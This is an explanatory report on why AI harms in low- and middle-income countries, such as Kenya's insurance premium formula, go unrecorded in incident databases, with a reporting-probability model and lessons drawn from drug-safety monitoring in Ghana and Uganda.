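# Detecting AI harms where few people report them

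## AI harms and the places where few are recorded

Governments, lenders, clinics and charities in low- and middle-income countries now use AI systems to decide who receives benefits, what families pay for health insurance and whether to approve loans, and to advise patients and farmers. Post-deployment monitoring means systematically tracking the effects of such a system once it is in use. Much of this monitoring depends on customers who complain, journalists who write stories and editors who add those stories to public databases. Where few people report problems, harm can be common but almost entirely unrecorded. The methods for finding harm in such places come largely from older fields, above all drug safety and field experiments on public services.

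In early 2024 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began answering people in gibberish. Users could see the fault and knew whose product it was, and the press reported it within days. By May the episode had an entry in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Agarwal and Nene (2025) use that entry as a sample record in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

The other failure concerns an elderly farmer and his wife in Murang'a County, Kenya, who drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. Kenya's public health insurer, the Social Health Authority, sets premiums for people without payslips by a formula that estimates their means from such things as the roof and the toilet. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, rebuilt the formula and ran the couple's answers to a government survey through it. A covered toilet, a radio and one year of vocational school pushed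 the estimate up, and the premium came out at more than 2.5 times what it should have been. A household in that position sees no error message, only a number. Kenyans were already registering in October 2024, and it took until May 2026 for Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Behind AI*, to lay out the pattern in public. (The authority maintains that the tool is equitable and protects low-income households, as Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reported.)

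### What counts as harm, and who is exposed to it

An AI harm is an injury, a loss, or the wrongful denial of something owed, to which the output of an AI system contributed. An inflated insurance premium is one example. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classes financial harm as harm to property and says that small incidents can add up to a serious one. This accumulation matters in insurance and welfare, where each household may lose a modest sum but the total may be very large.

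"Contributed" is deliberately weaker than "caused". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives a usable test, which is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system doesn't need to be sophisticated. The OECD's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions or decisions, so a plain regression that sets premiums counts, as do chatbots.

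The developer builds or supplies the system, and the deployer puts it to use on people. One organisation may do both, but often the roles are split. For example, a farmers' cooperative might offer a foreign company's chatbot through a local phone number. The cooperative cannot inspect the chatbot, and the company may not know which crops or languages it now deals with. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, concludes that a model can pass every safety evaluation at home and still do damage abroad because the institutions around it are different.

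*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. An analyst can count it in people, decisions or conversations, and the choice is harder than it looks. President William Ruto put registration with the Kenyan insurer at 33.7 million in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Kahenda's earlier *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums* also gives the number of people paying. Neither the number registered nor the number paying measures exposure to a wrong premium. The first includes salaried workers, whose contribution comes out of their pay without any formula, and the second leaves out everybody who saw the price and gave up, who may be the people the formula hurt most.

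### The systems at issue

Welfare and insurance targeting is the oldest of these uses. Economists at the World Bank helped formalise the "proxy means test" in the 1990s for countries where few households have income or tax records. The test uses a statistical model, fitted to a household survey, to predict other households' spending from their visible traits. Lighthouse Reports counts more than half a dozen low- and middle-income countries that have used such models, including Egypt, Indonesia and Rwanda. It adds that algorithms also select recipients of cash transfers in Jordan and old-age pensions in Peru. Mukami and colleagues report that Kenya also uses AI systems for student loans and food subsidies. They describe the insurance formula as the first meant to assess virtually every household in Kenya, where 83 per cent of the workforce is informal.

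Digital lenders work on a similar principle, scoring applicants from phone or payment records and answering in minutes. Orembo lists the quiet exclusion of informal workers by these scores among the ordinary harms that international safety work overlooks. Biometric checks compare a fingerprint or face with a stored record before somebody can collect a ration or payment. If the check fails to match someone who is entitled to food, that person goes home without it.

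Health and farming advice differs from these cases because the system may give a patient, a community health worker or a smallholder false information, rather than deny them something. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which found that machine translation had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. In farming, a poor harvest that follows bad advice is hard to distinguish from one caused by bad rain.

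There are no proper totals for how widely most of these uses have spread. Mengesha and colleagues say that for most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies and agencies knows how many people use a system or how many decisions it automates. So the people most interested in the scale of the problem lack a count of uses as well as a count of harms.

### How an event gets into an incident database

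Few laws require companies to report AI incidents, and those laws are narrow, so public knowledge rests on databases that gather news reports. The two best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which contributors and editors maintain, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in mid-2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

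The OECD monitor is nearly automatic. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor receives only the events with an AI-related tag, such as machine learning or facial recognition, which number about 1,000 a day. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and irrelevant items, first from summaries and then from the articles themselves. This produces between 10 and 30 new entries a day (the methodology page gives both figures). Articles that appear more than four days after the event tend to become separate entries.

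The tagging step leaves out some harms. A newspaper story about families who cannot afford their health premium never enters the process if the reporter does not know that an algorithm set the premium.

Contributors send AIID articles, court filings and posts, mostly ones they happened to read, and editors decide what qualifies. Atherton and McGregor ask editors for a specific event, an AI system that made a difference to it, and harm beyond ordinary friction. A study that documents a pattern without identifiable cases is recorded as an "issue", not an incident. These rules are sensible for an archive of events, but they suit a car crash much better than a formula that takes slightly too much from a very large number of people. Such a formula can be included once a newsroom has reported on it, but it will then usually count as one incident, however many households it affected.

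### Whose harms the databases hold

Few recorded AI incidents come from Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, found that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries supplied on average about 1.3 per cent of incidents in the OECD monitor and about 4.2 per cent of those in AIID. Based on the databases' mid-2026 totals, that is very roughly 120 records in the OECD monitor and 60 in AIID, for a continent of more than 1.5 billion people. Some of the gap is probably real, since fewer AI systems in use means fewer occasions for harm. But the AIID share is three times the OECD share for the same continent and the same months. This difference comes from how the databases search, as AIID scans regional outlets, including African news sources and fact-checking services.

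Most of the African records concern deepfakes, scams and other fraud. Iradukunda explains this by saying that such harms are easy to discover, while diffuse harms and those inside less visible institutions need monitoring that hardly exists yet on the continent. A deepfake has to circulate in public to have an effect, and fact-checkers look for it there, whereas a wrongly refused loan is not publicly visible. Deepfakes may also be very common in Africa, but the records would look much the same whether or not they were.

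Agarwal and Nene found a similar concentration in data from May 2024. Of 905 AIAAIC incidents, 424 concerned the United States alone, 59 the United Kingdom and 53 China, together about 60 per cent of the total. India had 21. In AIID, the leading news sources were the *Guardian*, *The Verge*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and four named people had submitted about half of all incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of how corporate filings match up with AI incidents, lists among its limitations that media-based databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

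Nobody can say how much news coverage distorts the picture of AI harms, because there is no independent count to compare it with. Such counts do exist for natural disasters. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compares German news about landslides with two outside reference sources. The global North accounted for about 46 per cent of landslide events in the news, against 14 and 24 per cent in the references. The shortfall fell mainly on middle-income countries and much less on the poorest ones, which is a reason not to assume that coverage simply tracks wealth. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding by Eisensee and Strömberg that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media. Landslides are easy to notice and leave bodies and photographs, so the news probably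 misses more of the less visible AI harms, such as an overcharged insurance premium.

### Why a low count is not a sign of safety

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

recorded harms ≈ exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

The harm rate is the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harm, once it has occurred, enters a given record. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot in a rich country holds a million conversations and does harm in one of every thousand. One in ten of those harms reaches a database, so 1,000 harms produce 100 records. A welfare formula elsewhere makes a million decisions and harms one household in twenty. Only one in ten thousand of those harms reaches the database, so 50,000 harms produce 5 records. Someone reading only the records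 would send inspectors to the chatbot, even though the welfare formula caused 50 times as many harms.

One in twenty is not an excessive guess. Lighthouse Reports cites a review for the Australian aid agency that found proxy means tests in four countries classed between 44 and 71 per cent of poor households as not poor. Researchers call such a mistake an exclusion error when it denies a benefit to someone entitled to it.

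Even if anyone knew the exposure, dividing the count by it would give the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability, with no way to separate the two, so the comparison would still fail. Records also vary widely in how many instances they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching records for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025. The twelve together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a few were composite accounts rather than single cases.

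The counts are still useful as a minimum for the true number. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend within one source is safer to interpret than a level, because a steady bias affects both years alike. This only works if the bias stays steady. TIME attributed part of the 50 per cent yearly rise in AIID's incidents from 2022 to 2024 to growing media attention. Similarly, a documentary about an insurance formula could sharply increase reports in a month when the formula did not change. Atherton and McGregor state that an absence of records is no evidence that a country or a sector has no incidents.

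### Three reasons for silence

"Nobody reports" covers three different situations, and a remedy for one of them can be useless for another.

Some people know that a system has wronged them and where to report it, but do not complain. The money at stake may be less than the bus fare and a lost day's wages, or they may fear the official who would receive the complaint or expect nothing to come of it. Mukami and colleagues describe volunteers who visit people's homes in Nairobi and help them through the insurer's questionnaire. Some respondents feel as if they are under investigation, so they probably file few appeals. In such places, somebody has to go and ask people about harms, in a way that takes little of their time or money and puts them at no risk.

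Other people would complain if they could. The complaint form may be on a website they can't open on a basic phone, it may be in English, which they don't read, or it may require a reference number that the clerk never gave them. Orembo's example of an automated welfare system with no way to appeal is the extreme case. These people need a different way to complain, perhaps a voice line in the local language or a trusted person who files for them.

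Other people do not know that AI was involved, or know it but cannot tell that its output was wrong. A borrower who is refused a loan blames the lender. A mother who receives the wrong dose from a health worker may never learn that it came from an AI tool. In Kenya, the insurer has faced heavy criticism over unaffordable premiums ever since its launch. But the people complaining could not tell that the formula erred systematically against the poor, because each household saw only its own premium and the authority has not disclosed the formula's weights. A better hotline would have collected more complaints about price, but finding the error required checking the decisions themselves.

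The three often occur together, and a deployer that sees no complaints cannot tell from the silence which of them it is looking at.

None of them depends on a country being poor. Orembo argues that safety rules written in rich countries assume working courts, data protection authorities and a press able to surface failures, and stop working where these are missing. But this support is uneven within rich countries too. Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to under-represent harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that unfolds as ordinary administration, all of which occur in every country. Children are a clear case. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 child-related AI incidents and observe that the child is often not the one who accepted the terms, set up the system or can seek redress. In Almendralejo, Spain,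 in 2023, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so a feedback button inside it could not have reached them. Their case is in the data because the images spread and reporters covered it.

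## How a harm fails to become a report

The reporting probability combines several smaller chances. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, and somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it has to be created and survive, and the record has to reach a person who reports it. The people or software maintaining the database have to pick up the report, and the event has to fit their definition of an incident.

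A harm must pass every filter to be reported. In one example that fails nearly all of them, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No borrower has the money to challenge it, and no journalist covers it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever names the pattern.

### Detection

People who read poorly may have to accept a dose or a premium without checking it against the leaflet or the rules, and those living hours from a clinic have no second opinion to compare with a chatbot's. So noticing a harm often falls to an intermediary, a person who uses or explains the system for others, such as a community health worker.

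Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, asked how such workers might handle the job. In mid-2020, before chatbots were common, they telephoned 21 female community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, India. Each had first watched a short video in which a health worker points a phone at a sick baby and a fictional AI app diagnoses pneumonia. Although the script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes, 17 of the 21 said they would trust it. Six said they would believe the app if it contradicted their own diagnosis.

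Most of the women were less deferential than that, but they were also very confident. Fifteen thought their training would help them recognize when the app was wrong, and only one considered that she might miss an error. Okolo and colleagues could not test this because the app did not exist, and people are often polite to interviewers about new technology. But they suspect that workers who know so little about AI and like it so much would not challenge its answers in practice.

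Later research on Indian health workers suggests the same. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a paper about an AI role-play trainer for these workers, reviews several studies. In one, even simple visual explanations of an AI diagnosis led to widespread misreadings, so adding an explanation to the screen may not help much. In another, workers preferred chatbot advice told as a story and relied on it uncritically in ambiguous cases. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes the related risk that workers discount their own expertise.

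People can trust health AI and still worry about it. In *Nteasee* (2024), a study of attitudes to health AI in Africa, between 74 and 78 per cent of respondents from the general public said they were likely to trust a health intervention that used AI. Yet 89 per cent had concerns, and 47 per cent were at least moderately concerned. People who both trust AI and worry about it may well notice errors if they have something to compare the output with.

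### Attribution

Even a person who knows that something went wrong may have no reason to suspect an AI system. Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how much they had heard or read about AI (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). The median share answering "a lot" was 34 per cent, with 53 per cent in Japan and 12 per cent in Kenya. In India it was 14 per cent, according to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*. India and Kenya were the only countries where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little.

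Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 people between January and April 2025, so awareness has probably risen since. Awareness also varied within countries. In Hungary, 49 per cent of men and 27 per cent of women had heard a lot about AI. In Poland, the share was 68 per cent among people who are online almost constantly and 26 per cent among those online less often. Pew also notes that in some countries people with less education were less likely to give an answer, so the survey may miss some of the people who know least.

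These figures are only a rough guide to how often people attribute harms to AI, and they probably overstate it. Someone can read about AI every day and still not know that a formula set their insurance premium. All 21 of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh said they knew nothing about AI, and some then sensibly worked out that the app must be "looking" at the baby's breathing.

Borrowers can also sense a pattern without knowing the technical terms for it. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 users of instant-loan apps in India. One woman guessed that men's higher pay and different digital habits might raise their loan limits, so she borrowed through her husband's phone and advised a friend to do the same. The lender's data would show only an application from a man.

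Shared and borrowed phones also make it harder to attribute a harm to AI. Many of these borrowers had relatives or close friends download the app, submit the application or manage the payments. They may see only the helper's summary, and no screen or message that mentions automation.

Institutions could make up for some of this by telling people when an algorithm has made a decision. But interviewees in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) said that inputs, model behaviour and outcomes were all opaque, while public trust in automation was high. If the deployer discloses nothing, education alone won't show people that an algorithm made the decision.

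### Recording

When a ration shop refuses someone verbally, that person has no record of the refusal. A loan app that rejects an applicant without an explanation also leaves the applicant without a record, unless they think to take a screenshot.

Existing records can disappear. One health worker told Okolo and colleagues about a paper register that went to a superior for approval and never came back. Records on phones are not much safer. Of the 17 women with smartphones, 12 shared them with their families, and one said her children had accidentally deleted important health reports.

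The way people cope with errors can also erase the evidence of them. Twelve of the 21 workers said they would run the app again if it seemed wrong, and some would repeat the test until it gave the answer they believed. If the app saves only the last result, the file will show a correct diagnosis and no sign of the earlier error. Ten workers were willing to enter a correction by hand, which would leave the evidence an investigator needs. Five were not, including one who said she already had too much to do.

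New Lines Magazine's *India's Digital Health Push Is Overworking Its Front Line Women* describes the workload of Rohini Pawar, a health worker in Maharashtra. After a day of field surveys and an evening of housework, Pawar still has to update supervisors in several WhatsApp groups and enter data in a growing number of government apps. A new form for reporting AI errors would add to this work.

### Disclosure

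People who notice a harm, blame the algorithm and keep the evidence may still tell no one. The interviews by Ramesh and colleagues are the most detailed evidence on why. The 16 men and 13 women they interviewed, mostly from Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, had all lost substantial income in the pandemic. Lending apps offered them money within minutes, while banks wanted documents they lacked and relatives gave humiliating advice. The lenders often kept 20 to 25 per cent of the loan as fees, charged interest of 15 to 35 per cent and demanded access to contacts, photographs and messages.

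Many borrowers nonetheless felt they owed the apps gratitude as well as money. They compared the apps to a friend in need, and several were delighted to join the study because they hoped to use it to thank the loan companies. One said that since the app helped when everyone else had abandoned them, "we cannot find fault with the app." When things went wrong, borrowers tended to blame themselves for borrowing carelessly or being bad with technology. They felt ashamed when they lost money to a fake app or were rejected without explanation, and that shame made them less likely to tell friends or seek help.

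These 29 people had all used the apps, and the most grateful were among those whose applications had succeeded, so the people the lenders refused may not all share that gratitude. Still, Ramesh and colleagues draw on earlier Indian research that found similar attitudes. That work combined 32 interviews with a survey of 459 people, of whom 79.2 per cent accepted decisions made by AI. The interviewees trusted AI systems, felt grateful for them, forgave their errors and blamed themselves when the systems failed. They also let AI guide their actions without much evidence that it worked.

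Fear also affects intermediaries. Three of the health workers in Uttar Pradesh said they would not tell patients if the app failed or disagreed with them, because the village might stop trusting them. One planned to say she felt unwell and would come back later. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* cites research in which health workers found diagnostic apps burdensome, partly because they worried about errors and accountability. A worker who expects to be blamed for a wrong diagnosis has a good reason not to report it.

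Interviews with developers and researchers of health AI suggest that even a determined complainant might not find an official able to act. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Wong and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 interviewees in 13 countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Colombia. They described a lack of formal training in AI ethics and governance among developers and regulators, dependence on foreign experts, and fragmented, reactive oversight. The interviewees came mainly from projects with funding from one Canadian agency, and none were patients.

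A public reply is also unlikely. Since early 2023, AIID's editors have tagged official responses from the companies and agencies behind each incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had one. It also reports tentative evidence that harmed organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do. A borrower who expects nothing to come of a complaint may be right.

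### Capture and scope

A report to a village office, a clinic supervisor or a local radio station must still be passed on before it enters a global database. A few prolific contributors supply much of AIID, so a report's distance from it depends on how many steps separate the place where someone speaks up from anything those contributors are likely to read.

A harm can be reported as the law requires and still be missing from the public record. Mengesha and colleagues explain that under the European Union's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them or share them publicly.

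Finally, a harm may fall outside what a reporting system covers. The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that an ordinary reader would call serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a few developers of the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. An inflated premium in Nairobi falls outside all these rules. AIID's definition is much wider, but a diffuse pattern of harm may still not count as an incident.

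### What happens when the stages multiply

The number of records one should expect is the number of harms multiplied by the probability of passing each stage:

expected records = harms × P(detection) × P(attribution) × P(recording) × P(disclosure) × P(capture) × P(scope)

Each probability applies only to the harms that have passed all the earlier stages. The table starts with 10,000 harms in each of two places, and all its figures are illustrative. The probability for scope is set to 1, which assumes the database accepts every harm of this kind.

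| Stage | Rural district: probability | Harms remaining | Capital city: probability | Harms remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | 0.6 | 6,000 | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| Attribution | 0.1 | 600 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| Recording | 0.2 | 120 | 0.4 | 1,600 |
| Disclosure | 0.3 | 36 | 0.6 | 960 |
| Capture | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 288 |
| Scope | 1 | 3.6 | 1 | 288 |

The same amount of harm produces about 4 records in the district and 288 in the city, an 80-fold difference. This difference is the product of smaller differences at five stages. Attribution contributes a factor of 5, capture 3, recording and disclosure 2 each, and detection about 1.3.

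Doubling the probability at any stage doubles the number of records, but some stages have more room to improve. In the rural district, the probability of detection is already 0.6, and raising it to 1 would yield 6 records instead of 3.6. The probabilities of attribution and capture are both 0.1, and raising either one to 1 would yield 36. An increase of ten percentage points in either would double the number of records, while the same increase in detection would add a sixth.

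On these figures, improving attribution or capture would increase reporting most if a given improvement were equally easy at every stage, which it probably isn't. Adding a line to the premium notice saying that a formula set the price would be easy, but persuading the operators of a foreign database to follow local-language radio would be harder. Even perfect attribution would leave more than 99 per cent of the harms unrecorded, so fixing one stage probably won't be enough.

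The best target also depends on the purpose. An insurer that wants to correct wrong premiums doesn't need AI attribution, because a household can complain about the price without knowing what produced it. The insurer also receives complaints directly, so it doesn't need them to reach an international database. Without those two filters, 10,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 gives 360 complaints, a hundred times the number of database entries. This assumes that people who don't suspect an algorithm are as likely as others to keep their papers and complain. If they are, the deployer's own complaint files contain many more reports than any public collection.

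### Why the stages depend on one another

Measuring each stage in a separate survey and multiplying the averages can give a badly wrong estimate, because the same people tend to do well or badly at several stages. Education and regular internet use, which are associated with awareness of AI in the Pew survey, plausibly also help a person keep a record and find somewhere to send it. Mengesha and colleagues say that biases related to language, media interest and victims' ability to speak up operate across the stages and compound.

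As a simplified example, suppose 10,000 harms must each pass two stages to be recorded. Half fall on well-connected people and pass each stage with probability 0.9. The other half fall on isolated people and pass each stage with probability 0.1. The average probability at each stage is 0.5, so multiplying the averages predicts 2,500 records. The actual number is 4,100, with 4,050 from well-connected people and 50 from isolated people. An analyst would see more records than predicted but learn almost nothing about the half of the harms that fell on isolated people.

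Improving one stage may also make another worse. Suppose a lender starts telling applicants that AI made the decision. More of those refused will know that AI was responsible, but some may conclude that a machine must be right and that arguing is pointless. If attribution doubles and disclosure halves, the number of records doesn't change. The notice could instead lead to more records, since a journalist might find a story about an algorithm more interesting than one about an ordinary refusal. The Indian evidence of deference makes a fall in disclosure plausible, but it comes from interviews and surveys about attitudes, which don't measure what people do after such a notice.

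### Who complains

Selection means that the people who complain differ systematically from those who don't, partly because an error can harm some people and benefit others. Households that are overcharged for insurance have a reason to complain, while those that are undercharged have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a formula overcharges 1,000 households and undercharges another 1,000 by similar amounts, and 50 of the overcharged households complain that their premiums are too high. The insurer would receive the same 50 complaints if the formula overcharged the first 1,000 and undercharged nobody.

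The two cases call for different repairs. In the first, the formula is inaccurate but roughly balanced, so an across-the-board cut would leave the insurer short of money while many households still paid the wrong amount. In the second, the formula overcharges households overall. Complaints can't show which case applies, however many arrive, because undercharged households don't complain in either. The same happens in welfare, where a family that the system wrongly turns away may appeal, but a family that it wrongly admits will not.

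The people worst affected may not complain, even though they have the most to gain, because a severe harm can use up the money, confidence and social support that complaining takes. In the study by Ramesh and colleagues, a lender sent one borrower's photograph and details to the borrower's friends and relatives over WhatsApp. The borrower lost friends and a job, attempted suicide at one point, and kept the distress from everyone. This case shows that people can stay silent about very serious harm, but the study did not compare people who complained with people who didn't, so it doesn't show how common this is.

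A deployer that relies on complaints may correct errors mainly for the people best able to object. If an insurer lowers the premium of each overcharged household that appeals but doesn't fix its pricing formula, complaints will fall while the households that could not appeal keep paying too much.

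## Voluntary reporting: the experience of drug safety

Drug regulators had to look for unreported harm long before AI systems came into use. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes monitoring AI in a similar way. It notes that studies done before a drug's approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants and leave out many kinds of patient. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not occur in a trial of that size, so some harms appear only after the drug goes on sale. Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of these harms. Its main tool is voluntary reporting, in which an authority waits for people to report suspected adverse reactions. Countries in a World Health Organization (WHO) programme have pooled such reports since 1968, and researchers have measured how many reactions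 the method misses.

### From a patient to a signal

Suppose a patient in Ho, Ghana, develops jaundice while taking tuberculosis medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) describes the route a report should take. The patient tells a nurse, who spends about five minutes filling in a blue form with details of the reporter, the patient, the suspected drug and the suspected reaction. A contact person at the clinic sends the form to a regional officer or straight to the national centre, which is part of Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority. Staff there enter it in a database, and a committee of medical experts judges whether the drug was responsible. The nurse and the patient should then hear what the committee decided. Patients can also bypass the clinic by using an app or texting a short code.

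The national centre forwards reports to VigiBase, the WHO's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026).

The experts' judgement is called causality assessment. They consider whether another drug or an illness could explain the jaundice, and whether it cleared up when the patient stopped taking the medicine. Stopping a drug to see whether the reaction ends is a "dechallenge", and giving it again to see whether the reaction returns is a "rechallenge". The experts then rate the link as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. Two other categories cover reports they cannot yet judge and reports they cannot judge at all.

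Many reports contain too little information to establish whether the drug caused the reaction. Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn (2023), in *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, found that only 11.3 per cent of 8,438 reports were well documented. Experts rated 54 per cent of the 35 reactions that reached them from Ho as "possible" and 20 per cent as "certain". Buabeng and colleagues count only the 20 per cent as true reactions, which is too strict because a "possible" reaction may be real but poorly described.

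A signal is evidence that a product may be causing harm, strong enough to justify an investigation. It usually requires several reports and often other information. Ghana's regulator combined reports with other evidence that people were widely abusing cough syrups containing codeine, investigated nationwide and withdrew the syrups' marketing authorisation. Signals can also start outside the reporting system. In Uganda, surgeons described children left paralysed after quinine injections in the buttock, and the press reported the story. The national centre investigated, and in 2010 the recommended injection site was changed to the thigh (Kiguba, Karamagi and colleagues, 2014, *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*).

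### How many reactions go missing

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had been reported to a voluntary system. The median under-reporting rate was 94 per cent. Even an intensive search misses some reactions, so the true rate may be higher.

The middle half of the under-reporting estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent, so the probability that a reaction was reported varied from 18 per cent down to 2 per cent. To estimate the number of reactions, an analyst would have to multiply the number of reports by less than 6 in one place and by 50 in another, so no standard correction can be applied to a raw count. Serious reactions also often go unreported. In five studies of general practice, median under-reporting was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent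 for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was still 95 per cent for serious reactions.

Very few drug safety reports come from Africa. Panajotovikj and Mestres put the WHO African Region's share of VigiBase at 1.6 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines. Masuka (2024), in *An Exploratory Bibliometric Analysis of African Pharmacovigilance Research Output Using SCOPUS*, cites a figure of 0.88 per cent from 2016. The share has probably grown, although the two figures may not cover the same countries and products. Scholefield, Mazhindu and colleagues (2026), in *The Burden of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa*, studied reports on 54 medicines between 2014 and 2023. They found that Africa, with 18 per cent of the world's population, supplied 1.02 per cent of the reports, about a twentieth of the rate per person elsewhere. Some of that gap must reflect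 differences in who gets which medicines.

The growth also depends on who pays for reporting. Masuka says that most African drug monitoring is funded indirectly, through programmes against diseases such as HIV and malaria. Before 2015, antiviral drugs accounted for 42.7 per cent of the African Region's reports in VigiBase and vaccines for 6.9 per cent. From 2015 onwards, antivirals fell to 17.8 per cent and vaccines rose to 34 per cent, as national immunisation programmes became more involved. Harm from a medicine outside any funded programme is much less likely to appear in VigiBase.

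Regulators often use 200 reports per million people a year as the target for a well-performing system. Uganda averaged about 6 per million between 2007 and 2012. Ghana's rate rose from 13 in 2012 to 126 in 2018, according to its regulator's newsletter, though Buabeng and colleagues also give a rate of 64 for 2018. The target measures only the volume of reports, and Ho shows that volume can reveal little about where a system fails.

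### Ho: reports that stopped at the municipal office

Buabeng and colleagues examined records from 2015 to 2019 at the municipal health office, a sample of clinics and hospitals, and the regional and national offices. They also interviewed 52 people. They counted a reaction as reported only if the form reached the national centre.

They found 1,227 recorded reactions, of which 35 had reached the centre. Of the other 1,192 (97 per cent), four were still at health facilities and 1,188 were at the municipal health office.

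The 1,188 reports came from public health campaigns that dewormed schoolchildren, gave girls iron and folate tablets, and treated whole communities with ivermectin, a drug against parasites. The municipal office organised these campaigns independently of the drug regulator. It received the reports of reactions but did not send them on, so no expert assessed them and they could not contribute to a signal. Because people had already reported these reactions, urging patients to report would have made no difference, but an arrangement between the two government offices to share reports might have recovered nearly all of them.

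This doesn't mean that patients in Ho readily report reactions, because the study could only count reactions that somebody had recorded. Outside the campaigns, it found about 40 records in five years for a population of over 200,000, so many reactions probably went unrecorded. All the reports that reached the centre came from four facilities, none of them private, and only one report came from a patient.

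The published totals differ slightly. The summary gives 1,237 reactions and 36 reports, while the results give 1,227 and 35. The summary's count of reports includes one about the quality of a product, and its 1,237 looks like an error, since the 1,192 unreported reactions and 35 reported ones add up to 1,227. Either way, 97 per cent of the reactions went unreported.

The reports that got through were also slow. They took a median of 41 days to reach the national centre, against a deadline of 28, and processing them for the expert committee took a median of 203 days. Only 7 of the 35 had gone on to VigiBase, after a median of 367 days. In an AI system that changes every few months, a fault could appear and disappear in that time.

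The number of reports each year rose and fell with the regulator's efforts to promote reporting. The centre received 2 reports from Ho in 2015, then 5, 9 and 19 in the next three years, as regional staff promoted reporting to health workers. In 2019 staff did less of this work, and the centre received one report. By the study's projections, the municipality recorded more than 500 reactions that year. An official who saw only the national database could have concluded that drug reactions in Ho had almost disappeared.

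### Why health workers don't report

Voluntary reporting of drug reactions relies mostly on health workers, who in turn rely on patients. In their 2014 survey of 1,345 Ugandan health workers, Kiguba and colleagues found that those who had received a patient's complaint in the past month had 19 times the odds of suspecting a reaction in that month. This was a much stronger association than for any other factor. Some of it is almost automatic, because a complaint is itself a reason for suspicion, but it suggests that workers seldom discover reactions on their own.

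About 15 per cent of the workers had reported a reaction in the past year, but only about 2 per cent had reported one to the national centre. The others who reported had told the head of their hospital, a district health director or somebody else nearby. None of the 12 who reported to a district director got feedback. As in Ho, local offices were receiving information that the national centre was not.

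Many workers also set too high a standard of proof. Sixty-four per cent said they would report a reaction only if they were sure the drug had caused it. But the purpose of collecting reports of suspected reactions is to let experts compare cases that no single worker could be sure about.

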